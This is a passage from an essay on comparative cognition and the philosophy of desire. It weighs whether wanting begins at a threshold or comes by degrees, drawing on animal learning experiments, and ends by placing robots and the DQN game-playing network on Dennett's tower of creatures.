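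The biologist Michael Levin wanted a scale that would also cover cells, tissues and machines. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he orders systems by the simplest kind of intervention that reliably changes what they do. To change how a mechanical clock behaves, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting. A dog's owner can train it with rewards and punishments without knowing anything about its brain, and a good reason may be enough to change what a person does.

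Levin also reuses the 1943 classification as a scale that runs from passive matter through feedback to higher orders of prediction. It suits him because it covers machines as well as living things. But it mixes criteria, so a higher place on it doesn't mean more of a single thing called cognition.

*Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of the framework, follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. In its account, intelligence comes in degrees. The highest forms involve consciousness and thinking about one's own thinking, while the lowest need only persistence and plasticity, the two properties that Nagel proposed and that Lee and McShea measured. An agent can be a cell, an organism, a person or a social group, provided its parts are integrated well enough to achieve goals on a different scale from their own.

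Levin's work on planarians, which are small flatworms, illustrates the second rung. A piece cut from a planarian can regrow a whole worm. Levin and his colleagues briefly blocked the electrical connections between cells in such pieces, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, though their DNA was unchanged. Levin compares this to resetting a thermostat. However, the treatment could also have pushed the tissue from one stable condition into another, like flipping a light switch, which has no stored target to correct toward.

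Ranking systems by how to influence them lets researchers try the simplest methods first and see whether they work. But a system's rank then depends partly on the researcher's tools. A traveler who shares no language with her hosts is hard to move with reasons, but she is no less able to reason. The third rung is also too broad. An experimenter can train both a model-free rat and a model-based one with pellets, but only the model-based rat stops responding as soon as the pellets lose their value. Changing the value of an outcome is therefore a separate method of influence, which would belong between training and giving reasons.

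The five questions make the three schemes easier to compare.

| Question | Ackoff and Emery's systems | Tomasello's agents | Levin's means of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors? | Yes, from the lowest type | Yes, in all four types | Yes, once there is a setting to change |
| Learns from results? | From goal-seeking up, if it has memory | No type depends on this | Yes, if rewards and punishments work |
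| Stops seeking an outcome that has lost its value? | Purposeful systems could, but the definition doesn't require it | No type depends on this | Not separated from other training |
| Acts on an expectation? | Purposeful systems, when they pursue an objective | Planning grows more complex from type to type | In the predictive classes of the 1943 scale |
| Examines and changes what it pursues? | Purposeful systems change goals, perhaps without examining them | Most clearly when people hold one another to shared goals | Yes, if reasons can change its goals |

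None of the three uses the devaluation test to mark a rung, so none determines whether overtrained mice belong above or below mice with less training.

### Species are not rungs

In *Scala Naturae* (1969), the psychologist William Hodos and the anatomist C. B. G. Campbell criticized a common practice in comparative psychology. The title is Latin for "ladder of nature", the old idea of ranking every other living thing below humans. Psychologists would compare animals such as fish, rats, cats and monkeys and treat the differences as stages in the evolution of intelligence. But rats are not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys, because all of them are living species on different branches. Hodos and Campbell argued that only comparisons that represent a common line of descent can show how a kind of behavior evolved.

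Suppose squirrels can do something that lizards can't. The ability may have appeared in mammals, or the common ancestor of both may have had it and lizards may have lost it. Comparing only these two species can't settle which happened. If frogs and fish also lack the ability, the first explanation becomes more likely, because the second would require several separate losses.

Tomasello's scheme is the most exposed to this criticism, although he uses living animals only as models of the ancestors his claims are about. The lineage that led to today's lizards has been changing for as long as the one that led to squirrels, so a lizard may be a poor guide to the vertebrates both came from. Crows are also hard to fit in, because they belong on the reptile side of the tree and a scheme built along the human line has no obvious place for a bird that makes tools.

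Ackoff and Levin don't claim that their types appeared in order, so Hodos and Campbell's objection doesn't apply to them directly. But anyone who uses either scheme as a ladder assumes that a system on one rung can do what the rungs below require, and this assumption also needs evidence.

Godfrey-Smith says that evidence for a real sequence of two capacities, X and Y, would have to show that X always evolves before Y and that creatures keep X when they gain Y. Everything with Y will then also have X, unless some lineage has lost X. Such a sequence is compatible with a branching tree, since X may appear once, near the trunk, and Y may appear later on several separate branches that already have X.

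### Classical conditioning before learning from reward

Godfrey-Smith applies the test to the two kinds of conditioning. He describes a type of animal that has no floor in Dennett's tower, the Humean creature, which is capable of classical conditioning. It is named after David Hume, who thought that ideas that occur together come to prompt each other.

In a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng found that classical conditioning is very common among bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, which include most familiar animals from worms to people. Learning from reward is patchier.

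| Animals | Reports of classical conditioning | Reports of learning from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bees, crabs, crickets | Yes | Yes |
| Spiders, wasps | Yes | No |
| Annelid worms, such as earthworms | Yes | No |
| *C. elegans* | Yes | No, though its food aversions are a borderline case |
| Sea anemones | Yes, in one species | No, though some become less bold after losing a fight |
| Millipedes | No | No |

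The animals reported to learn from reward are a subset of those reported to learn by classical conditioning. But a missing report is weak evidence that an animal can't learn from reward, because the experimenter may have used the wrong stimuli, and journals are less likely to publish failures. Godfrey-Smith gives missing reports more weight for *C. elegans*, because many laboratories study it closely.

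He also gives a reason to expect this order. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, but at first only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. If A responds to food and B to a bell, and the food and bell regularly occur together, B will often be active when C fires. Connections between neurons that fire together tend to strengthen, so eventually the bell alone makes C fire. This mechanism is enough for simple classical conditioning. Learning from reward also requires something in the animal to register how an act turned out and change how it acts next time.

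The biologist Björn Brembs doubts that classical conditioning and instrumental learning can be separated neatly. A rat that presses a lever and gets food could be learning that pressing predicts food, just as it might learn that a bell does. Godfrey-Smith answers that an animal capable only of classical conditioning could learn this and expect food whenever it happened to press, but it would still have no reason to press again.

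Newer experiments have complicated these ladders. Godfrey-Smith remarked in a footnote that box jellyfish seem to be the most sophisticated animals outside the bilaterians, and that he didn't know whether anyone had tested them. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested one species in 2023, in *Associative Learning in the Box Jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*. These jellyfish hunt among mangrove roots and have to avoid bumping into them. The researchers put them in a round tank with pale gray stripes on the wall that looked like distant roots. At first the jellyfish often swam into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they were keeping about 50 percent farther away and hitting it half as often.

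Bielecki and colleagues count this as learning from the results of an act. In a second experiment, they removed one of the animal's sense organs, which carries several eyes, and paired moving gray bars with a weak electric pulse. Bars that had previously had no effect on the organ began to trigger the signals that make a jellyfish turn away. The pulse came regardless of what the organ did, so this part of the study looks more like classical conditioning. The same year, a group led by Gaëlle Botton-Amiot reported that a sea anemone can learn to associate light with a shock.

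These results weaken the claim that only bilaterians learn from reward. Either that ability is older than the split between jellyfish and bilaterians, which happened perhaps 650 million years ago or more, or it evolved separately in jellyfish. The results don't break the nesting, since nobody has shown that any animal can learn from reward but not by classical conditioning.

### Four paths, some of which meet

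Godfrey-Smith thinks the sequence probably breaks down beyond learning from reward. He suggests that an animal might then become more sophisticated by learning more abstract rules, reasoning about causes, imitating others, or building an internal map. He names the first two kinds of creature after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the last after the psychologist Edward Tolman.

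Honeybees are the best-known invertebrate example of abstract learning. Researchers trained bees to choose the larger of two objects, then showed them a new pair in which the smaller object was most like the one that had earned a reward. The bees still chose the larger one, so they had learned something about relative size and weren't just returning to a familiar object.

New Caledonian crows are well known for making tools, but they missed the shortcut that two-year-olds found on Alex Taylor and colleagues' puzzle box. The researchers concluded that complex tool use isn't enough for an animal to invent a causal intervention. However, two-year-olds grow up with toys, doors and boxes designed by people, and crows have much less experience of such things.

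In the later study by Boeckle and colleagues, the crows also chose the right tool for a device that was due to come back. If that was planning, the species is advanced in one ability and has made no progress in another. If each crow had only learned a rule for each device, it was still at the stage of learning from reward. Under either reading, crows don't rank simply above or below a two-year-old.

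Imitation occurs in animals with little social life, including tortoises and stingrays. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so Godfrey-Smith thinks imitation almost certainly evolved several times. Cecilia Heyes suggests that it often needs no special mechanism, because ordinary associative learning can produce it in an animal that pays attention to others. If so, imitation is often not a separate path from associative learning.

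An ability that evolves later also needn't be an improvement, as Alan Rogers showed in 1988 with a model of a population in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy. Suppose the right behavior brings a benefit of 10 and learning it uses up 2, so every learner ends up with 8. Copying uses up nothing. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy learners who have found the right behavior, so they get close to 10 and spread. But the environment changes from time to time, and as imitators become common, more of them copy other imitators whose behavior is out of date. Once only 80 percent of copies are right, imitators also average 8 and stop spreading, and the population does no better than it did before anyone copied.

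The evidence for maps is strongest in rats and bees. Honeybees can find their way home after experimenters have disrupted the simpler methods they might use, such as tracking the distance and direction they have flown. Octopuses forage in long loops and get home reliably, often from a new direction, but nobody knows how they do it.

Godfrey-Smith tentatively describes how these abilities are distributed among animals. Bees can map, handle abstractions and copy each other, but may have no rich idea of cause. Octopuses can perhaps map and imitate, with little use for abstraction. He draws the result as a network, because an animal can take more than one path and paths that have split can meet again. For example, causal reasoning may lead to the internal testing of options that defines Dennett's Popperian creatures, and this may or may not require some facility with abstraction.

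### What is left of the ladder

A short sequence survives Godfrey-Smith's test, in which inherited responses come first, then classical conditioning, then learning from reward. He adds that a simpler sensitivity to reward, such as pulling back when something hurts, is probably older than learning from reward and part of its basis. That supports the order of the first two of the five questions, since an animal that withdraws from a painful touch corrects its present situation without changing how it will behave next time.

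Even this sequence may be contingent. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from reward without being capable of classical conditioning. Classical conditioning may just be so useful and so easy to evolve that every lineage with a brain complex enough to learn from reward already had it. An order that arose this way would tell us little about a system that engineers built and trained for some other purpose.

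Dennett wanted his four creatures to mark plateaus, where a major change had settled in, while keeping Darwin's gradualism. A network can have plateaus too, but different animals may reach them by different routes. Attempts to rank creatures by how they represent the world seem to face the same difficulty. *Some different ways to think* describes a framework of that sort, inspired by Dennett's, that was meant to be simple but was "soon out of hand", according to the abstract.

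Godfrey-Smith accepts that later research could find one innovation behind several of the paths. If so, animals that are good at one of the abilities should usually be good at the others, even in distantly related groups, and damage to the shared mechanism should impair all of these abilities. Without such evidence, the last three of the five questions have no established order. One animal may act on an expectation but keep working for food it no longer wants, and another may do the reverse.

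## Whether wanting begins at a threshold or comes by degrees

If the capacities behind purposive behavior evolved along branching paths, there may be no single level at which creatures start to want things. On the threshold view, there is still such a level, because wanting begins once a particular capacity is present. On the continuum view, systems want things to a greater or lesser degree, and no one point counts as the beginning.

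### What comes in degrees

"Wanting comes by degrees" can mean three different things: that the capacities behind wanting are graded, that the word "wants" has vague borders, or that wanting itself is graded. Age is graded, but where people can vote from 18, nobody has a partial right to vote. "Heap" is vague, since no particular grain turns a few grains into a heap, yet a pile of 10,000 grains isn't more of a heap than a pile of 5,000. Tallness itself is graded, and "tall" is also vague. The continuum view is right only if wanting is graded as tallness is, and showing that memory or learning varies between species isn't enough to establish that.

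The strength of a desire is separate from the degree to which it counts as a desire. A passing wish for a mango is weak, but it is as much a want as a starving man's desire for bread. Conversely, an overtrained rat may press a lever vigorously even though its pressing hardly seems to express a want for the food.

Creatures may also differ in how much of their behavior depends on preferences. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) uses "preference" to mean an inner state that represents the value of an outcome or act. An animal might rank its foods in fine detail but switch between feeding and other activities without using any ranking. Spurrett thinks having preferences requires less than having desires, because preferences needn't be conscious or play a part in anyone's reasons.

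### Error correction, learning and reward

The lowest threshold anyone proposes for wanting is error correction. If we know a thermostat's setting, we can predict what it will do on a cold night or after someone opens a window, much as knowing what a person wants helps us predict what they will do. But people contain feedback loops that work against what they want. During an eye examination, a woman may want her pupils to stay wide, but they narrow when the doctor shines a light. A defender of this threshold can consistently say that the loop wants less light and the woman doesn't, but this adds nothing to what we know about the loop from its response to light.

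In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that wanting requires learning that gives an inner state its role in controlling behavior. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools, and the bending turns on the heat because an engineer, knowing that it indicates temperature, connected the strip to the heater. A rat can learn to press a lever when a light comes on because pressing then brings food. An inner state that indicates the light comes to control the pressing during the rat's own life. On this account, a desire is roughly a state that makes the animal receptive to a certain reward, so that getting the reward strengthens the act that led to it.

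Inherited wiring therefore falls below Dretske's threshold. He accepted this for moths that dodge when they hear a bat, but it is harder to accept for a newborn baby who cries for milk before anyone has fed her. Suppose a machine made an atom-for-atom copy of a trained rat. The copy would press a lever when hungry and stop when full, but on Dretske's account it would want nothing, because it has no learning history. A defender could reply that a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. That is true, but we ascribe wants partly to explain what an animal will do next, and the copy would do whatever the original would.

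Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) explains desire in terms of a creature's current reward system. Desires typically move us to act, please us when we satisfy them, and determine what counts as a reward for us, but Schroeder treats only the last as essential. On his account, wanting a mango for its own sake means that representing oneself as having one feeds into a system that produces a learning signal, which in mammals depends on dopamine. Someone who can neither move nor feel pleasure could therefore still want things.

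An obvious counterexample to Schroeder's view is a woman who loses only the ability to learn from reward. If she still goes to the fridge when she believes there is a mango in it, it is hard to deny that she wants one. Schroeder could answer that real injuries aren't so selective. Parkinson's disease, for instance, destroys dopamine-producing cells and makes it hard for patients to start moving. That is evidence about human brains, but a creature built differently might have wants without learning from reward.

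### Acting on what an outcome is worth now

The criterion behind the devaluation test is that wanting begins when an animal represents an outcome whose current value controls its behavior. Its main advantage is that it identifies what the animal wants. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, describes another advantage. A rat that has only linked a bell with pressing a lever will press whenever it hears the bell. A rat that has also learned that pressing brings food will press only when it is hungry, and it could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when it is thirsty. The second rat can use its information about the bell for whichever motive is active, as a person can use beliefs.

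Thirsty rats are a difficult case for the devaluation criterion. In an experiment Papineau describes in *Human Minds*, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. When the rats were thirsty instead, only the sugar water could relieve their thirst, but they didn't favor the chain until they had drunk sugar water while thirsty. By this criterion, the rats at first didn't want sugar water to quench their thirst, although they were thirsty and had learned how to get it.

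A defender can say that the rats wanted to drink but hadn't yet learned that sugar water would relieve their thirst, much as other rats pressed less for pellets only after eating them when they weren't hungry. This explains the thirsty rats' choices, but it means the criterion tests for wanting particular things and not for thirst itself.

Papineau would place the start of wanting lower in the hierarchy. He argues that a fish's hunger already represents food, because its biological purpose is to make the fish do things that get food. But hunger would have that purpose even in a fish that kept returning to food that made it sick, so this kind of representation requires much less than the kind the devaluation test detects.

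### Drives and preferences

Kim Sterelny proposed a later starting point for wanting in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He distinguished drives such as thirst, which signal that the body has left its normal state, from preferences, which represent a change to make in the outside world.

Sterelny's argument, as Spurrett (2015) reconstructs it in *The Natural History of Desire*, starts with beliefs. Outside cues can mislead an animal. Fireflies, for example, find mates by approaching the flashes of their own species, and some predators imitate those flashes to catch them. An animal can therefore gain from beliefs, which combine several cues and guide several kinds of behavior. But the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so thirst should be a reliable signal. Sterelny asked what an animal would gain by "routing action (say) through preferences about drinks" when the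 sensation of thirst would do. He concluded that preferences evolved late, perhaps only in the human lineage and a few other species, and that even people rely on them only part of the time. His clearest cases were games like chess and bridge.

Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be hard to read too. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, so the body has to combine many signals before they can guide it toward warmth. Even with accurate signals, an animal must still choose between a drink and safety when there is a predator at the waterhole. Spurrett thinks many animals, including some insects, therefore have a use for preferences.

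Papineau disputes Sterelny's claims about what only preferences make possible:

- Sterelny thought that preferences free an animal from needing an immediate good feeling. Papineau answers with the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliott, who had lost normal emotional reactions and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without deciding.
- Sterelny thought that preferences can aim at the outside world. Papineau points out that the male sex drive already does, since its target is fertilization and not a lower hormone level.
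- Sterelny thought that preferences let animals acquire new wants. But an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and many birds and mammals learn this way.
- Sterelny thought that preferences let several motives shape one act, as when sparrows call others to join them at a risky feeding site. Papineau expects any animal to do this unless its motives call for incompatible acts, in which case one motive has to win.

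The last reply overlooks a real difference between drives that compete for control and a ranking that combines them. Suppose a bird can feed at one of three sites. Site A scores 10 for food and 1 for safety, site B scores 7 for each, and site C scores 1 for food and 10 for safety. If the stronger motive takes control, the bird goes to A when hunger is stronger and to C when fear is stronger, but never to B. A bird that adds the scores goes to B, which totals 14, while the other two total 11 each. Experimenters could test for this difference, but nothing about the test suggests that only humans and their close relatives would pass.

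Papineau concludes that human preferences differ from a seagull's in degree, because people can represent more things and so learn to value more things. *The benefits of rule following* also finds Sterelny's account not fully successful, and draws the line between organisms that react by reflex and organisms that consult explicit inner representations of what they ought to do.

### Working out new means

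*The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) opens with Papineau realizing that he needs a haircut. He chooses the barber in Camden Town because the one down the road will want to talk philosophy. He decides to walk because the tube will be crowded and the weather is good, so he had better put on the right shoes. Someone might hold that wanting, properly speaking, begins with this kind of reasoning from ends to means.

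Papineau doesn't hold this view, since he credits fish with drives that represent food. He was looking for what separates human minds from those of other animals, but his search is a good test of whether means-end reasoning has a clear starting point.

Papineau began with a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators. If a predator appears and there are no apples at hand, the primate has the information it needs to work out that it should shake a tree. He considered whether only humans can combine facts like this to do something that neither they nor their ancestors have found to work. Pavlov's dog also does something new when it approaches at the sound of a bell, so he then asked whether only humans can use a new means to an end. The thirsty rats did so when they pulled a chain, because neither they nor their ancestors had ever quenched their thirst that way.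 He thinks they did it by linking learned tendencies. Sugar water had become desirable in itself, thirst came to arouse the desire for it, and that desire prompted them to pull the chain.

The last candidate Papineau (2001) considered in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* was learning by watching. He held that animals learn means to ends only from first-hand experience. But in one experiment, Japanese quail copied another quail's pecking or stepping only if they had seen it get food for doing so. Papineau described his search as a failure.

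Differences between individual animals also make a threshold hard to set. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, discuss 84J, a rhesus monkey from a troop of about 1,000. It is the only one that can open the local coconuts, which it carries to a concrete dock and tosses in a distinctive way. If wanting required this sort of ingenuity, 84J might want coconut and the rest of the troop might not, however eagerly they ate it. Means-end reasoning is therefore too high a threshold for wanting, whether or not it is a suitable one for intelligence.

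### The argument from small steps

The proposed thresholds range from thermostats to human planners, and each has awkward cases. Some people conclude that there is no threshold to find. Their argument can be set out using Janet's ancestors:

1. Janet's ancestors form an unbroken line back to a single-celled organism, and no parent in the line differed greatly from its child.
2. No small difference can turn a creature that wants nothing into one that wants something.
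3. Janet wants something.
4. So her parents wanted something, and so did each ancestor in the line, back to the cell.

The gradation need not stop at single cells. In an interview with Thought Economics, Michael Levin defends the idea that cognition came before life.

Evolutionary theory supports the first premise well. Dennett describes his own gradualism as a view that "abhors giant leaps". Some steps were large, as when an early cell took in a bacterium whose descendants now supply our cells with energy, but wanting is unlikely to have begun then. The argument could also follow Janet's own growth from a fertilized egg hour by hour, in even smaller steps.

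The second premise causes the trouble. If the cell wanted nothing, then by this premise neither did its offspring, nor theirs, all the way down to Janet. We can therefore use the same reasoning to conclude either that the cell has wants or that Janet has none. This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain isn't a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap, so it seems that there are no heaps.

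Dennett discusses a similar puzzle in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so it seems that there can't have been any. He takes this as a reason to stop looking for the first mammal rather than to doubt that mammals exist. The puzzle also gives us no reason to call a trout slightly mammalian.

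Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with premises like the second. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, and still others think truth comes in degrees. The last answer fits the continuum view best. Suppose the statement that an ancestor wants something can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. If that degree never rises by more than 0.001 from parent to child, the second premise is almost true at every step, but after 1,000 steps the degree could have gone from 0 to 1.

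Even this answer doesn't show that the cell wants something. The value of v could stay at 0 for two billion years and then start to rise. Wanting would then come in degrees and still have a beginning. Critics of such numbers find an exact starting point as hard to believe as an exact boundary for heaps. But the argument from small steps gives no reason to assign a bacterium a small positive number rather than zero, and it doesn't apply to thermostats, which aren't in Janet's family tree.

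### "Sorta" wanting

Dennett also thought that talking about degrees of wanting helps to explain minds. If we explain a person's wants by parts of the brain that have the same kind of wants, we then have to explain those. In *Intuition Pumps* he recommends saying that the parts "sorta" want things, meaning that each does a fraction of the job. Their own parts do still less, until we reach parts so simple that we can describe them without mentioning wants.

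Saying that a part "sorta" wants something works as a method of explanation, but "sorta" can be taken in two ways. It may mean that the part wants something to a small degree, or only that it does something wanting depends on. A cook can call batter "sort of a cake" without claiming that it is a cake to a small degree. Someone who holds the threshold view can accept the second meaning. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same ambiguity. It moves from thermostats through wasps to more flexible animals, and explains that evolution keeps producing animals that "behave as though they want things" because general strategies for reaching outcomes work against more obstacles. This explanation would work equally well if wanting began at some point along the way.

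According to AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism*, an abstract for a talk, Dennett had come to the stronger view by 2017 that a genuine mind has to consist of parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. The talk extends this to desire, arguing that complex desires must be built from simpler ones. On that view, a mind needs low-level wanting, which is more than a convenient way of describing its parts.

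Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, apply the idea to the body's cells and tissues, which their subtitle describes as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". They observe that biologists readily describe how a cell copies DNA or attacks invaders, but don't think this commits them to ascribing purposes to it. Levin's two-headed flatworms show why someone might want to ascribe purposes to tissues, since resetting a tissue's target can be easier than altering its parts.

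However, a passage from the essay, reproduced in Mind Matters (2020), makes it harder to put everything on one scale. Levin and Dennett call all organisms physical mechanisms, but they see "a profound difference" between mechanisms that people design, such as clocks, and those that natural selection assembles. If so, a cell may differ from a thermostat in kind, not just in how much it wants. The essay's case also depends on how much biologists gain by treating cells as agents, which can be useful even if cells are not literally agents.

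### Gradual causes with sudden effects

A threshold can exist even if everything leading up to it changes smoothly. The steering machine discussed earlier multiplies its distance from the goal by 1 − k at every correction. If k is 1.99 and the machine starts 4 cm from the goal, it is within 0.03 cm after 500 corrections. If k is 2.01, it is nearly 6 m away. A change of about 1 percent in k determines whether the machine settles at the goal or swings farther and farther from it.

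A rat in a devaluation test could show the same kind of switch. Suppose it mixes the two kinds of value described in the section on habit, with a share w for the value it works out and 1 − w for the stored one. After the food becomes nauseating, the computed value of pressing is −1 and the stored value is still 1, so the value of pressing is

w × (−1) + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − 2w

The rat presses if w is less than 0.5. With long training, w might fall smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1, but the rat would suddenly start pressing as w passed 0.5. Rats at 0.51 and 0.49 would be almost identical inside. So a sudden change in behavior doesn't prove that wanting begins at a threshold, nor does a smooth change in its causes prove that it comes by degrees.

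Papineau's comparison of frogs with other animals is a better candidate for a sharp change that matters. A frog uses different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, and brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities without the others. Each piece of information is tied to one kind of behavior. An animal that recognizes a fruit tree, and goes to it for shade when hot and for fruit when hungry, has information that serves two motives. The second connection may strengthen gradually, but the number of motives served goes from one to two with no step between. It is still vague how strong a connection must be to count.

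Dennett holds that evolution was gradual but produced a large difference between humans and other animals. In his 1994 lecture, he puts humans "right off the scale of intelligence" that ranks pigs above lizards, because language lets each person draw on what others have worked out.

### Wanting as a cluster

A middle position treats wanting as a cluster of capacities. No single one is necessary, several together are sufficient, and a creature can have some without the rest. A reasonable list would include correcting errors, learning from results, acting on an outcome's current value, using the same information for different motives, combining facts learned separately, and weighing one want against another. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, adds the ability to try different means to the same end after one fails. She argues that animals with this ability may have reasons of their own even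 if they can't put those reasons into concepts.

If the view is right, an animal should sometimes have some of the parts without the others, and there is some evidence that this happens. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press, but they keep pressing if a brief flash comes before each of the free deliveries. They seem to be sensitive to cause and effect. Yet Papineau agrees with Sterelny that the experiments show them using this knowledge only to press levers. So a rat may use its information about a bell for more than one motive but use its knowledge of causes for only one act.

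In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that desire and belief could have evolved separately, even though they normally work together to produce action. One could have been useful before the other existed, just as people patented a way of storing food in tins more than four decades before anyone had a general-purpose can opener. Spurrett's evidence is model-free learning, which ranks the available acts without an internal model. A creature that learned this way would have something like preferences without anything like beliefs.

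Spurrett is cautious about this evidence, because a chess program may count as model-free even though its programmers give it the position of every piece, so it never has to work out what it is looking at. It is much less plausible that beliefs came first, because beliefs that never affected what a creature did would not benefit it. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, agrees that keeping track of opportunities is useless to a creature that can't prioritize them.

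A creature with preferences but no beliefs would have half of what the working definition requires for wanting. A threshold theorist has to decide whether that is enough. On the cluster view, wanting can be partly present, and we can specify which part. This differs from the continuum view, because having one feature of wanting isn't the same as having a small amount of it.

The cluster view's weakness is that its defenders have to choose the features. Galen Strawson would put pleasure and displeasure at the top of the list, and a list that included them might exclude creatures that pass every behavioral test. The view also gives no rule for how many features are enough. It is still the best of the three positions, because it fits animals whose abilities come in different combinations and doesn't imply that a thermostat wants anything. Among the features, sensitivity to an outcome's current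 value deserves the most weight, because it gives the best evidence of which outcome a creature wants.

### Five cases

The views differ on whether each of these systems wants the end its behavior seems directed at: a thermostat set to 20 degrees, a bacterium swimming toward a chemical it can't use, an overtrained rat pressing for a pellet that now nauseates it, a scrub-jay hiding nuts in the room where it gets no breakfast, and a person going for a haircut.

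| Wanting requires | Thermostat | Bacterium | Overtrained rat | Scrub-jay | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Yes | Yes, loosely | To reach the lever, yes; for the pellet, unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Learning that gives a state its role (Dretske) | No | No | It did while learning | Yes, if learning shaped its choice of room | Yes |
| A reward system (Schroeder) | No | No | Not now, since the pellet is no longer a reward | Probably | Yes |
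| Current value controlling action | No | No | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Preferences beyond drives (Sterelny) | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes, though not for everything people do |
| Means-end reasoning | No | No | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Nothing in particular (continuum) | Very slightly | Slightly | Somewhat | More | Most |
| Enough of a cluster | One feature | One or two | Several in the rat, few in this act | Several, some disputed | Nearly all |

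The thermostat comes surprisingly close to passing the devaluation test. If someone turns the dial down, the heater stops at once, as if warmth had lost its value. But the thermostat doesn't register that the heater warms the room. If a fault sent all the hot air outside, the thermostat would keep the heater on indefinitely, whereas a rat that acts on what it knows about pressing a lever will press less once pressing makes no difference.

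The bacterium fails for a different reason. The chemical it swims toward is worthless to it, but this does not change how it swims.

How we judge the rat, like the overtrained mice, depends on whether we are grading animals or acts. A continuum theorist who grades animals will place the rat above the bacterium, but one who grades acts has to say that the rat's pressing expressed more of a want after a week of training than after a month. That position is possible, but it means that an animal's place on the scale can fall with practice.

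How to classify the jay depends more on experiments than on philosophy. Suppose a jay hides nuts in one tray and kibble in another, then gets ill from eating nuts somewhere else. If it avoided the nut tray on its next visit, before tasting any of the hidden nuts, its searching would meet the current-value criterion. This wouldn't show whether it had hidden the nuts because it wanted breakfast the next day.

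## Robots and reinforcement learners on the ladders

Researchers know how they built a robot or a trained network and can often read and change its internal states, whereas they can only infer what happens inside a jay when it hides a nut. Even so, some of these machines are hard to place on the ladders because they combine abilities in ways that animals don't seem to.

### Robots on Dennett's tower

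The roboticist Alan Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore sorted Winfield's robots by Dennett's four kinds of creature. The simplest, Copybots, are small two-wheeled robots that learn movements by watching each other (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021, *Experiments in Artificial Culture*). Each Copybot starts with one or more "dances", such as driving in a triangle, and alternates between performing and watching. It can't read another robot's program, so it works out a dance from how the other robot's image moves and changes size in its camera, which introduces errors. In one run, a robot copied a triangle as an angular figure of eight. The next two copies happened to be accurate, and the figure of eight came to dominate the dances the two robots had stored.

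Another version of the Copybots also learned from reward. Robots that could imitate more experienced ones learned faster than those that relied on reward alone, and copying errors sometimes sped up learning further.

A later group of robots has a "consequence engine", a simulator inside the robot that contains models of its surroundings and its body, and an exact copy of its controller. The engine typically tests about 30 possible next actions every half second, simulating 10 seconds ahead for each. If the simulations run one after another, they cover about 300 simulated seconds in half a real second, which easily meets Rosen's condition that a predictive model run faster than the world.

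Two such robots were programmed to pass each other safely. They did so smoothly in about four out of five trials, usually because one turned aside first. In the remaining trials, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and shuffled about like people meeting in a corridor before getting past.

| Robot | Darwinian | Skinnerian | Popperian | Gregorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Copybots | Yes | No | No | No |
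| Copybots that also learn from reward | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robots with a consequence engine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Storybots (proposed) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Storybots would tell each other what their engines predict, for example that turning left leads into a wall, and the listener would run the story in its own simulator.

Copybots learn from each other, but Winfield and Blackmore deny that they are Gregorian because they have no internal model, which the two call "the defining characteristic of Gregorian creatures". In Dennett's scheme, however, an internal model marks the Popperian floor, so the argument works only if each floor includes the abilities of those below it. The table breaks this nesting, because the robots with a consequence engine are Popperian without being Skinnerian. Those robots don't learn, and their engine clears its memory after every cycle. A better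 reason to exclude Copybots is that a copied dance doesn't help them test or choose anything.

The "Darwinian" column is also generous. Winfield and Blackmore fill it in because they chose each design from many possible ones, but a designer who rejects a bad plan on paper does what a Popperian creature does. An earlier blog post, *Walterian Creatures* (Winfield, 2007), proposed a separate floor for artificial creatures, which might one day download skills from each other and redesign their own bodies. That would rank creatures partly by origin, unlike Dennett's tower.

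### Playing games with and without a model

DQN, short for deep Q-network, reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how it works. The network receives the pixels on the screen, produces a joystick action, and gets the change in the game score as its reward. It is model-free, so it learns a value Q for each action in each situation. Its prediction error has an extra term that the lever-pressing rat didn't need:

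error = R + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − Q

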